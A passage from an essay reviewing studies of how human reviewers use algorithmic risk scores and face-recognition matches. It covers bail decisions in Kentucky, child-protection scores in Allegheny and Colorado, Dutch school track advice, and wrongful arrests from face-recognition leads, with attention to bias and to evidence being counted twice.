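In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. The researchers therefore found no evidence of automation bias, meaning deferring to a machine where one would not defer to a person. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that is negatively stereotyped in the Netherlands.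 Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert again made no significant difference.

The participants followed advice selectively whether a person or a machine gave it. An agency that replaced its expert advisers with an algorithm would have neither created nor removed the bias among these participants.

The experiment doesn't show that participants misjudged the advice itself. Someone who wrongly believes that teachers from the minority are weaker starts with a higher estimate of the probability that such a teacher performs poorly. The same advice is then more likely to raise that estimate enough for them to follow it, even if they give it the same weight for every teacher. The stereotype is still wrong and still harms the teacher, but telling participants how accurate the algorithm is would not help much if the error lies in their prior belief.

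The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly pursued parents for fraud and relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

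This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both who took part and when, so it can't show which difference mattered. Civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence at any time, because their work has trained them to treat cases alike or because they expect to have to justify their decisions. The scandal is a reason to doubt that training alone protects people, since civil servants ran the benefits system.

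The civil servants may also have recognised what the experiment was about. After months of news about discrimination, an official who reads about a minority teacher with a poor score may guess why the researchers chose that name or background. That official would answer the survey carefully but might still act differently on a busy day at work. In that case, officials would really have become more aware of discrimination, but the experiment would overstate how much this affects their ordinary decisions.

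The result among citizens may also have been partly luck. Two of the three experiments tested selective adherence, and only the smaller one found it, so a small sample doesn't obviously explain the null result. If the scandal caused the null result, selective adherence should return as memories of the scandal fade, and it should also have weakened among citizens who followed the news. Neither should happen if the civil servants' training was the cause.

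In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe their design for a replication of the citizen experiment that randomly assigns some participants to a condition that makes them more accountable before they decide. If those participants show less selective adherence, accountability would be a more likely reason for the civil servants' result, even without a scandal.

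### Black and white defendants with the same score

In the United States, the research is mainly about race and criminal courts. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, laypeople predicted how risky defendants were. Showing them a risk score led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants, a pattern Green and Chen called "disparate interactions". Testing a score for equal accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that decisions based on it will be equal, because people may respond to the same score differently.

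In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) looked for the same thing among real judges in Kentucky, where a bail law introduced a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The study covered 383,080 initial decisions about male defendants by 563 judges between 2009 and 2013. After the law took effect, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

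Albright then checked whether the racial gap had changed because different judges responded differently to the law. That explained most of the change for low-risk defendants, but for moderate-risk defendants a gap remained even when she compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. She took this as suggestive evidence that judges interpreted the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News reported more bluntly that "for white defendants, moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", while judges treated the label as a warning for Black defendants.

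Albright's later analysis, in the March 2024 version of her paper on recommendations, makes that reading less certain. It covers 142,089 decisions from a shorter period. Before the law, judges released 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, after adjusting for their exact scores and other details of the case.

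When the analysis allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the eight-point difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant, so most of it came from differences between judges. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in more than half of Kentucky's counties, but in a handful, more than 30% are. Judges whose share of Black defendants was ten percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about four points less.

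So a Black defendant was worse off largely because of which judge took the call, and that judge may have been just as reluctant to release white defendants. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, judges had different standards for acting on the recommendation, but their beliefs about risk may have been the same everywhere. Her data can't confirm this explanation, because the link between the racial makeup of a judge's defendants and the judge's response to the law was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural.

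The two analyses don't flatly contradict each other, because the 2024 version pools low- and moderate-risk defendants, which could hide a difference confined to moderate-risk ones. But the 2019 data span a change in the scoring. In March 2011, less than three months before the law, Kentucky changed the points for seven of the questions and raised the bottom of the high-risk band from 13 to 14, so "moderate" did not mean quite the same thing before and after the law. The 2024 version starts after this change, which makes it the stronger evidence. Race no longer appears in the abstract or outline of the April 2025 Albright version.

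Individual judges could have read "moderate" differently by race without believing that the tool was less reliable for one group. Judges saw only the label, which covered every score from 6 to 13. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 compared with 5.3), so a judge might have guessed that a Black defendant labelled "moderate" was nearer the top of that range. That guess could be correct on average and still be unfair to a Black defendant who scored 6. Telling judges the exact score would remove the reason for guessing.

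The score contributed to unequal treatment, but the judges' departures from it contributed more. Albright calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendation, and had set money bail for everyone at high risk, 94.8% of white defendants and 91.5% of Black defendants would have avoided money bail. The actual figures after the law were 46% and 36.7%. Judges' discretion made the outcome much harsher for both groups and the gap between them almost three times as wide.

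### Judges and poorer defendants

A defendant's income can also affect how judges use a risk score. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested this in an experiment, summarised by Palo Alto University, with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of the same case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the case included a risk assessment.

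The assessment made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one, although it contained the same information about both. This held after the researchers controlled for judges' characteristics, such as sex, race and politics.

One possible explanation is that a risk assessment changes how judges weigh poverty without changing what they believe about poor people. A judge might otherwise see hardship as a reason for mercy, but once the assessment has turned their attention to future crime, they may see it as a sign that the defendant will offend again.

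The experiment has limits. The researchers had tentatively expected no such interaction. With about 85 judges per version, the effect of the assessment would have to differ between the two defendants by roughly 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Experiments of this size tend to exaggerate the effects they find because they miss smaller ones. The judges were also sentencing an imaginary person from a short description.

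Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied what happened when a large Texas county introduced a risk score for bail. Detention before trial fell, and the drop seemed to be mainly among poor defendants. This contrasts with the sentencing experiment, but both results could hold. Poor people are the ones who stay in jail because they can't pay, so they gain most from any move away from cash bail, even if judges are still more suspicious of them at a given score. The Texas result shows that poor defendants can benefit overall even if judges outside the experiment read their scores more harshly.

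### When the score changes the standard for acting

Skeem and colleagues' result could come from a change in how risky the judges thought each defendant was or in how much risk they would accept. Green and Chen (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that neither this experiment nor an earlier one with 83 law students can separate these explanations. They designed their own study to do so.

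The researchers recruited 2,140 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and had them decide on either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. They then compared the decisions that participants with and without a risk score made about people they considered equally risky.

Scores made participants' predictions more accurate and also changed what participants decided at the same perceived risk. In the loan setting, participants became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the pretrial setting, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%.

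This can widen a racial gap even if no one treats race as a reason. Suppose people detain 30% of defendants they see as having a 40% risk and 50% of those they see as having a 60% risk. After they start using a score, they detain 25% of the first group and 60% of the second. If 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants are in the riskier group, detention rises from 42% to 46% for Black defendants and from 38% to 39% for white defendants. The gap grows from four percentage points to seven, though defendants with the same perceived risk are still treated the same.

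Green and Chen found small effects, and their participants were not judges. They argue that professionals are open to many of the same influences as laypeople, but judges in real bail hearings have colleagues, habits and a public reputation that online participants lack. The experiment is most useful as a warning about how people measure success. An agency could find that the score had improved its reviewers' predictions without noticing that they had also become less willing to take a risk on anyone.

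### Advice that matches the reviewer's own view

The prior beliefs discussed so far have mostly been about groups, but reviewers also form an opinion of the individual case and may then use the flag to confirm it. In *Confirmation Bias in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied psychologists who received an AI recommendation for triage, the decision about what care a patient needs and how soon. The psychologists trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their own judgement.

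People almost inevitably accept advice more readily when it recommends what they were already going to do. The difference in trust is more revealing, but part of it can also be reasonable, because a tool that disagrees with a reviewer's well-founded opinion is more likely to be a poor tool.

Suppose a teacher thinks a new detector is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. She is 90% sure that a student is honest, and the detector flags the student's essay. Given that belief, a good detector would have a 14% chance of flagging the essay, and a useless one 50%. She should therefore lower her confidence that the detector is good from 50% to 22%. If the detector had passed the essay, she should have raised her confidence to 63%.

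The mistake is to use that lower trust to discount the same flag. With her original trust in the detector, the flag should raise the chance that the student cheated from 10% to 23%. If she lowers her trust before considering the flag, it raises the chance to only 14%. Her belief in the student's honesty has then counted twice, once in the starting probability and once as a reason to doubt the software.

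The same error works against a student she already suspects. A flag that matches her suspicion makes the detector seem more accurate, and she may then give the flag extra weight because she trusts the detector more. After a term of this, she could be sure that the software works well, even though she has only checked its flags against her own opinion.

### Attitudes to AI in general

A reviewer may also have a general view of AI unrelated to the case. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how such attitudes affect error detection. They gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had planted the errors, and they measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

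A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall than those who liked AI. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Distrust may help some people catch errors without being enough to protect a whole profession. In the Greek grading experiment, teachers distrusted AI and still deferred to its harsh grades. The two findings seem to conflict, but Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes, whereas the Greek experiment measured the effect of an AI label on teachers who were sceptical on average.

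Nobody assigned the attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason, such as being more careful. The missing data are also a concern, since more than half of the participants had not answered the attitude questions. These participants performed about as well as those who liked AI.

The first three figures were all wrong for a random half of the participants and all correct for the rest, but this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. One reason may be that participants had to notice the errors themselves, and some were hard to see. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

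Half of the participants in the experiment had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures as a result. Beck and colleagues present this as a harm, since more errors got through. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark a figure as wrong. The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for other factors, so the extra step changed the kind of mistakes people made but did not increase the total.

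The sceptics' advantage also depends on the mix of right and wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more of the AI's figures, including more of the correct ones, and more than half of the figures in the test were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors but also rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 25%. On the seven test tables, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 74% of the time. A school that picked its most sceptical teachers to review flags would catch more false accusations, but it might make more mistakes overall if the detector were accurate.

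## When does a score reduce bias that was already there?

A score can correct a reviewer's mistaken belief, although prior beliefs can also distort how the reviewer uses the score. Suppose a teacher must decide whether two equally able pupils could cope with a harder type of school. She puts the chance at 60% for one and 30% for the other, whose parents are immigrants. Both pupils then get a test result that is 20 times as common among pupils who can cope as among pupils who can't. By Bayes' rule, her estimates should rise to 97% and 90%, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to seven. If she recommends the harder school whenever the chance is above 50%, she would have recommended it for only the first pupil before the test, but would recommend it for both afterwards.

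The result helps because it is strong evidence about something she had misjudged. It would help less if the test underrated immigrants' children even more than she does, or if she believed good results from some pupils but dismissed them from others. A score is therefore most likely to reduce bias when it gives reviewers information they lack or misjudge for one group, when it is no more biased than they are, and when they follow it equally for everyone.

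### How a fair score can widen a gap

Suppose two groups of 100 people are equally likely to have broken a rule. Without a score, reviewers investigate 50 people in group A and 60 in group B. They then get a fair score that recommends investigating 30 people in each group and clearing the other 70. They follow every recommendation to investigate, but they also investigate 7 of the 70 people it recommends clearing in group A and 28 of the 70 in group B.

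Suppose a biased score flags 30 people in group A and 50 in group B for investigation. The reviewers notice that it exaggerates the risk in group B, so they drop 18 of the 50 cases in group B and only 2 of the 30 in group A.

| | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without a score | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Fair score, always followed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Fair score, followed unevenly | 37 | 58 | 21 |
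| Biased score, always followed | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Biased score, overridden unevenly | 28 | 32 | 4 |

The fair score reduces investigations in both groups, but mostly in group A, so the gap between the groups doubles. Kentucky's bail recommendation likewise helped white defendants more than Black ones. Uneven overrides of the biased score, however, nearly close the gap.

A small gap doesn't show that reviewers investigated the right people, since the 18 cases they dropped in group B might all have been real violations. Whether the score reduced bias also depends on the reviewers' gap before it was introduced. A gap of four is smaller than both the biased score's gap and the gap in the reviewers' own earlier decisions. But if the reviewers' earlier gap had been only three, introducing the score would have widened it, even though their overrides undid most of the harm.

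### Proctors and test takers of different nationalities

Some of the earlier evidence on exam proctors suggests that a machine's signal might make them more even-handed. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) found that proctors were less likely to report test takers of a similar nationality to their own for breaking the rules, and more likely to report those of other nationalities. Gender and age made no apparent difference.

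Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgement alone. That is plausible, because a proctor has to judge whether a glance away from the screen is suspicious, while software can measure everyone's typing the same way. But Belzak, Burstein and von Davier say the finding needs more research. Cases with an AI signal may also involve different kinds of misconduct, such as copy-typing, which leave proctors less room for interpretation whether software or a proctor notices them first.

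Duolingo's later experiment with fake AI alerts is another reason for caution, because proctors at first upheld far more alerts against Chinese test takers than against Western ones. An AI signal may direct suspicion more fairly without making proctors fairer when they check whether it is justified.

### A test result that can only help

The Dutch school system offers a much larger test of whether a score changes how reviewers treat disadvantaged groups. Dutch pupils usually start secondary school in the track their primary teacher recommends, and the tracks range from basic vocational courses to preparation for university. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2026) covers pupils who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016.

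Teachers made a provisional recommendation in March, and pupils later took a computer-marked national test. If the result pointed to a harder track than the teacher had recommended, the law required the teacher to consider an upgrade, though the teacher could refuse. A low result did not lead to a downgrade.

Because the test had fixed cutoffs, the researchers could compare pupils who were almost identical. If a pupil recommended for HAVO, the easier of the two main academic tracks, scored at least 540 points, the teacher had to reconsider the recommendation. One lucky answer could separate a pupil with 540 from one with 539. The researchers compared pupils exactly at each cutoff with those one point below who had the same provisional recommendation, and adjusted for how strict each primary school was.

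Teachers usually kept to their first opinion. They upgraded between 4% and 20% of pupils at the cutoff, depending on the track and year, and no more than about 2% of those just below. The estimates imply that for every 100 pupils at the cutoff, the test led to about 11 extra upgrades. About six went to pupils who could finish the harder track, four of whom would otherwise have finished in an easier one. The other five went to pupils who could not finish it.

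Ichino and colleagues argue that the upgrades were worthwhile, because having to change track harms a pupil less than missing a qualification they could have earned. Even if both mistakes count equally, the upgrades did slightly more good than harm overall, though not in the academic tracks.

Immigrant pupils at the cutoff received more upgrades than native pupils with the same potential. Among pupils first recommended for vocational tracks, those from households with below-median incomes also received more upgrades than richer pupils. The researchers found no such difference by income in the academic tracks, or by gender in any track. Just below the vocational cutoffs, richer pupils received more of the rare exceptions, possibly because their parents pressured the teacher. A rule that makes teachers reconsider may have given poorer pupils a review that some richer parents could get by asking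 for one.

Ichino and colleagues suggest that the test changed teachers' beliefs about immigrant and poorer pupils more than about other pupils. This would make sense if teachers had been less sure of their first judgements of these pupils, for example because a child was still learning Dutch. But the study recorded teachers' decisions, not their beliefs.

The comparison at the cutoff also can't show that the extra upgrades corrected a bias. The researchers call recommendations fair if pupils with the same potential have the same chance of a high one, whatever their background. By that definition, giving immigrants more upgrades is unequal treatment unless teachers' first recommendations had been too low for them. Earlier research suggests such recommendations are often biased, but the comparison can't test this because it starts after the teacher's first recommendation. Immigrant pupils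 who could not finish the harder track also received more upgrades, and some of them had to change track later because of the extra encouragement.

The comparison between groups also assumes that teachers' decisions depended only on facts recorded in the data, such as household income and the mother's education. The researchers acknowledge that teachers who considered behaviour in class would violate this assumption. Reaching the cutoff might itself encourage pupils or parents, even if the teacher changes nothing. When the researchers allowed for that, their minimum estimates of how often the test led to an upgrade were similar.

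### Did the Allegheny score narrow the racial gap?

Two claims in the evidence for child protection scores seem to conflict. One is that hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected a score that would have widened the racial gap. The other is that giving workers the score narrowed the gap.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20 and nobody else. They put the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children at 20 percentage points under this policy and nine under the workers' actual decisions.

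The county then sent them better data. These are the shares of children investigated according to the corrected analysis, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
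| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held after the data were corrected, but the finding that the score alone was more accurate than the workers did not. In the corrected data the score was slightly less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better.

The imaginary policy would also have investigated many more families than the workers did, which could explain part of its larger gap, but not all of it. Investigating only the children whose scores triggered the county's "mandatory" label would have covered about a quarter of all the children and still left a gap of nearly 12 points.

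To find out how workers had narrowed the gap, the researchers observed and interviewed 13 of them in 2021. Workers thought the score was often too high for families with long records in public systems, such as past reports, arrests or publicly funded medical care, and that Black families were more likely to have such records. A few workers consciously tried to reduce racial disparities, but most said the reduction was a side effect of looking at the whole case (GroupLens, 2022). They might, for example, disregard a ten-year-old prison sentence that had nothing to do with the current report. Some of these explanations may be hindsight, because the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed workers the racial gaps before asking about them.

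Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Cheng and colleagues had already acknowledged that the county did not automate its decisions, but pointed out that critics feared it might one day do so to save money. Their comparison is relevant to that fear, but it can't show whether introducing the score made decisions fairer than before.

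Rittenhouse and colleagues tested that second question with 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After its introduction, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

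The improvement came mainly from reports with the highest scores, where the tool recommended an investigation by default and a supervisor had to approve any override. Before the tool, workers were more likely to investigate Black families than white families with the same score. A default can narrow that gap by making workers treat high-scoring Black and white families the same way. So even if scores differ widely by race because families' records differ, using them can still reduce the gap between Black and white families with similar scores.

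This is a comparison over time, so another reform could have caused the change. The researchers found no sign that the racial gap was shrinking before the county adopted the tool. For removals, they also compared neglect reports with abuse reports, which the county must by law investigate whatever the score, and got a similar result. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool. The corrected data in the table show the investigation gap narrowing much less, from 7.8 points to 7.1, but they cover fewer years, count children instead of reports and are not adjusted for changes in the kinds of cases.

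### A randomised trial in Colorado

Random assignment makes it possible to separate a score's effect from the effects of other reforms. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 estimating the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The score used the family's past records but not race or the current allegation. Workers did not have to look at it, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of cases.

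Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An index that combined six kinds of admission linked to maltreatment also fell (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six kinds in advance, but not how they would combine them. They show that several other combinations give similar results, although one is weaker (p = 0.10).

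The teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more children overall, or more children with high scores. When they had the score and decided against an investigation, the child was less likely to come to harm later. Their notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history left workers more time to think about the current report. Nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where workers had written that something was unclear.

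Without the score, the teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The score lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 13 points, mostly among those with low scores. A worker who assumes that a Black child is at high risk may reconsider after seeing a score of 3. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the true effect could be much smaller. The trial was also too small to rule out that some Black children came to harm because nobody investigated.

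The gaps in later harm between groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank, by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills argue that if every effect from a large decrease to a large increase seemed equally likely beforehand, the data would mostly rule out wider gaps by ethnicity, sex and income. They don't make this claim about race.

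Some of the trial's results have changed as the researchers corrected their work. In an earlier version, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injury admissions. Earlier drafts also included a highly significant reduction in disparities, which came from a software error. In one draft, workers with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring children, but that result disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow group that didn't use the tool.

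The county could not legally let the score decide alone, so the trial did not test this. Grimon and Mills instead calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Hispanic and low-income children would have faced more investigations than they did when teams made the decisions, whether or not the teams had the score. As in Allegheny, the workers' judgement seems to have limited a gap that the score alone would have produced.

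*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) describes a second trial, in which supervisors in Northampton County received a score along with the usual case records. The trial covered 4,752 reports over 14 months. Supervisors arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the score narrowed them.

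### What the successful cases have in common

In the Dutch schools and the child-protection agencies, reviewers knew things the score did not include. Teachers had taught the pupils, and the Colorado teams had read the current allegation. The score added a standard measure or a summary of records that were hard to read quickly. Reviewers could also decide against the score.

Reviewers followed the score more closely in some places than in others. Colorado's teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, while Northampton's supervisors did more for them. In Allegheny, the strongest evidence of a smaller racial gap comes from cases where workers had the least freedom to ignore the score. The Kentucky judges and the experiments on selective adherence suggest that more discretion isn't always fairer. Discretion helps if reviewers use it to correct the score's mistakes, but not if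 they use it to make exceptions for people they already favour.

The scores that reduced bias were not necessarily less biased than the reviewers. Used alone, the Allegheny score would have produced a wider racial gap than the workers did, though a wider gap can also reflect real differences in risk. Reviewers may be able to make up for a flawed score by overriding it when it is wrong, but no trial has given them scores with different amounts of bias to measure how much of that bias they can correct.

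No one has randomly varied the other conditions in these settings either. In Colorado, larger teams had bigger gains in fairness on some measures, but the county did not assign team sizes at random. A teacher with an AI detector usually works alone, and no trial has tested whether a detector's score narrows or widens the gap between groups of students in real misconduct cases.

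## How can a lead come to be treated as proof?

The trials of child-protection scores followed workers who saw a score and soon made a decision. A flag that starts an investigation can have more influence, because it also affects what evidence people collect. Typically the flag names one person, and investigators then look mainly at that person, reading ambiguous details as signs of guilt and not looking for signs of innocence. By the end, the file seems to hold several separate reasons for suspicion, although they all stem from the flag. Police use of face recognition is the best-documented example, because wrongful arrests lead to lawsuits, which leave detailed records.

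### From 73 faces to one arrest

In January 2023 a Detroit man, Laurence Walker, told police that someone had stolen his car at gunpoint after he had spent hours with a woman he didn't know. Levy, the federal judge who later heard the case, describes what the police did next in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

A camera at a petrol station had filmed the woman returning Walker's stolen phone. Detective LaShauntia Oliver sent images from the video for a face-recognition search, which produced 73 candidates. An analyst narrowed these to one, Porcha Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager confirmed the choice. The next day another detective put an eight-year-old mug shot of Woodruff in a photo lineup, and Walker picked her. Oliver looked at Woodruff's criminal record and asked for an arrest warrant, which a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved.

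Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February while she was getting her children ready for school (Michigan Public, 2025). She was eight months pregnant. Oliver saw at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video, but said she couldn't disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff spent about ten hours in custody and then went to hospital with contractions. Two days after the arrest, Oliver applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records without mentioning the pregnancy. Oliver later testified that she had wanted to check the records to "clear her even more". The court dismissed the charges on 7 March.

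The police also had a lead that didn't come from the software. The day before the lineup, Walker and the man caught driving his car had said the woman was called Trinidad, and the driver said he was her Facebook friend. The lineup could show only whether Walker would pick Woodruff. Her lawyers argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have shown that she was pregnant.

### Why the lineup added so little

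Walker's choice may not have been a second piece of evidence, though it looked like one. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the civil-liberties group filed for a man arrested in Florida, explains why. Face-recognition software searches for people who look like the culprit, so any innocent person it returns will resemble the culprit. Police then fill the rest of the lineup with people who resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to be the closest match to the face the witness remembers.

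Suppose a witness picks the culprit from 60% of lineups that include the culprit. If police came to suspect an innocent person for reasons unrelated to appearance, the witness might pick that person only 5% of the time, so the witness is 12 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If software chose the innocent person for looking like the culprit, the witness might pick that person 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A detective who was 25% sure of the suspect's guilt before the lineup should be 80% sure after an identification in the first case, but only 33% sure in the second.

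Woodruff's criminal record may have added even less evidence. If a search covers only mug shots, everyone it returns has been arrested before, whether or not they committed this crime.

Independent corroboration is evidence that would probably look different if the software had named the wrong person. An innocent lookalike would not usually have left fingerprints in the stolen car or had a phone at the scene. Investigators also have to be willing to clear the suspect if the evidence points the other way. A detective who checks phone records but dismisses a result that doesn't support the match hasn't tested the lead.

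### How a label changes a face comparison

Police often rely on someone comparing the two faces by eye, and the software's answer can influence that person too. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 343 volunteers, who judged whether each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers were told that a computer or another person had already judged each pair. For each pair, half of these volunteers were given the answer "same person" and half "different people", so the answers carried no information about who was in the photographs.

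| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers still rejected three quarters of the false matches, so human review remained useful despite the label. The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. Labels changed how much similarity volunteers needed before they called two faces a match, but volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well with labels as without them.

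If the software is usually right, a reviewer has good reason to accept a weaker resemblance after it reports a match. But the reviewer's "yes" is then partly based on the software's result, so a file that lists both doesn't contain two independent findings.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 laypeople an image of a culprit and three possible matches, all of whom were presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the culprit than the face with the lowest (an average of 4.2 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more likely to name the candidate with the highest score as the culprit.

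Biographical details had the opposite pattern, with a weaker effect on similarity ratings but a clear effect on decisions. In another task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison when this crime took place, and one as having served in the coast guard. Among participants who named a culprit, 51% chose the man with the similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison at the time, and 23% the coast guard veteran.

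Information about past crimes can be a legitimate reason to suspect someone, but it isn't evidence that two photographs show the same face. If the person comparing the faces has already used that information, a detective who considers it alongside the match counts it twice. The experiment can't show why biographical information affected decisions and match scores did not, because the faces in the biography task were all Black and those in the score task were all white. Most participants also failed the attention check, which may explain why so many chose a man who was in prison.

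Professionals can be influenced too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a later experiment, Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of computer fingerprint searches. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

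Software can still improve face comparison overall. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes earlier experiments in which people were more accurate with help from a real face-recognition system than alone. It also describes one in which people followed a made-up algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them, which suggests that a warning on a match may have little effect.

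### When evidence of innocence turns up

The Florida case shows how investigators can find evidence of innocence and continue anyway. The account below comes from the ACLU's complaint, and no court has ruled on whether it is true.

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed a screen showing the security footage, and a sergeant in the sheriff's office ran an image through face recognition. The sergeant reported a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, but the figure measured only how similar the images were.

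The investigator, Scott O'Connell, phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the culprit. The restaurant's manager, who had described the culprit as a regular customer, then picked Dillon from a lineup. A search of number-plate camera records found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime.

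The number-plate result was weak evidence of Dillon's innocence, since he could have travelled in another car. The manager's description was much stronger, because someone who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular customer. According to the complaint, O'Connell left the number-plate result, the description and the phone call out of his warrant application. He did write that the manager had picked the same man as the software. A judge reading the application would have seen two sources that agreed and no evidence against them. Officers arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

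An investigator can also treat evidence of innocence as evidence of guilt. In 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police because its software had matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned. Killinger showed the officer a valid driving licence in his own name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state licensing office. On that theory, a genuine licence made the conspiracy look more sophisticated. The officer's supervisor told him to arrest Killinger so that they could check his fingerprints. This was a good independent test, but they ran it after the arrest. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

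### Why "for investigation only" doesn't prevent this

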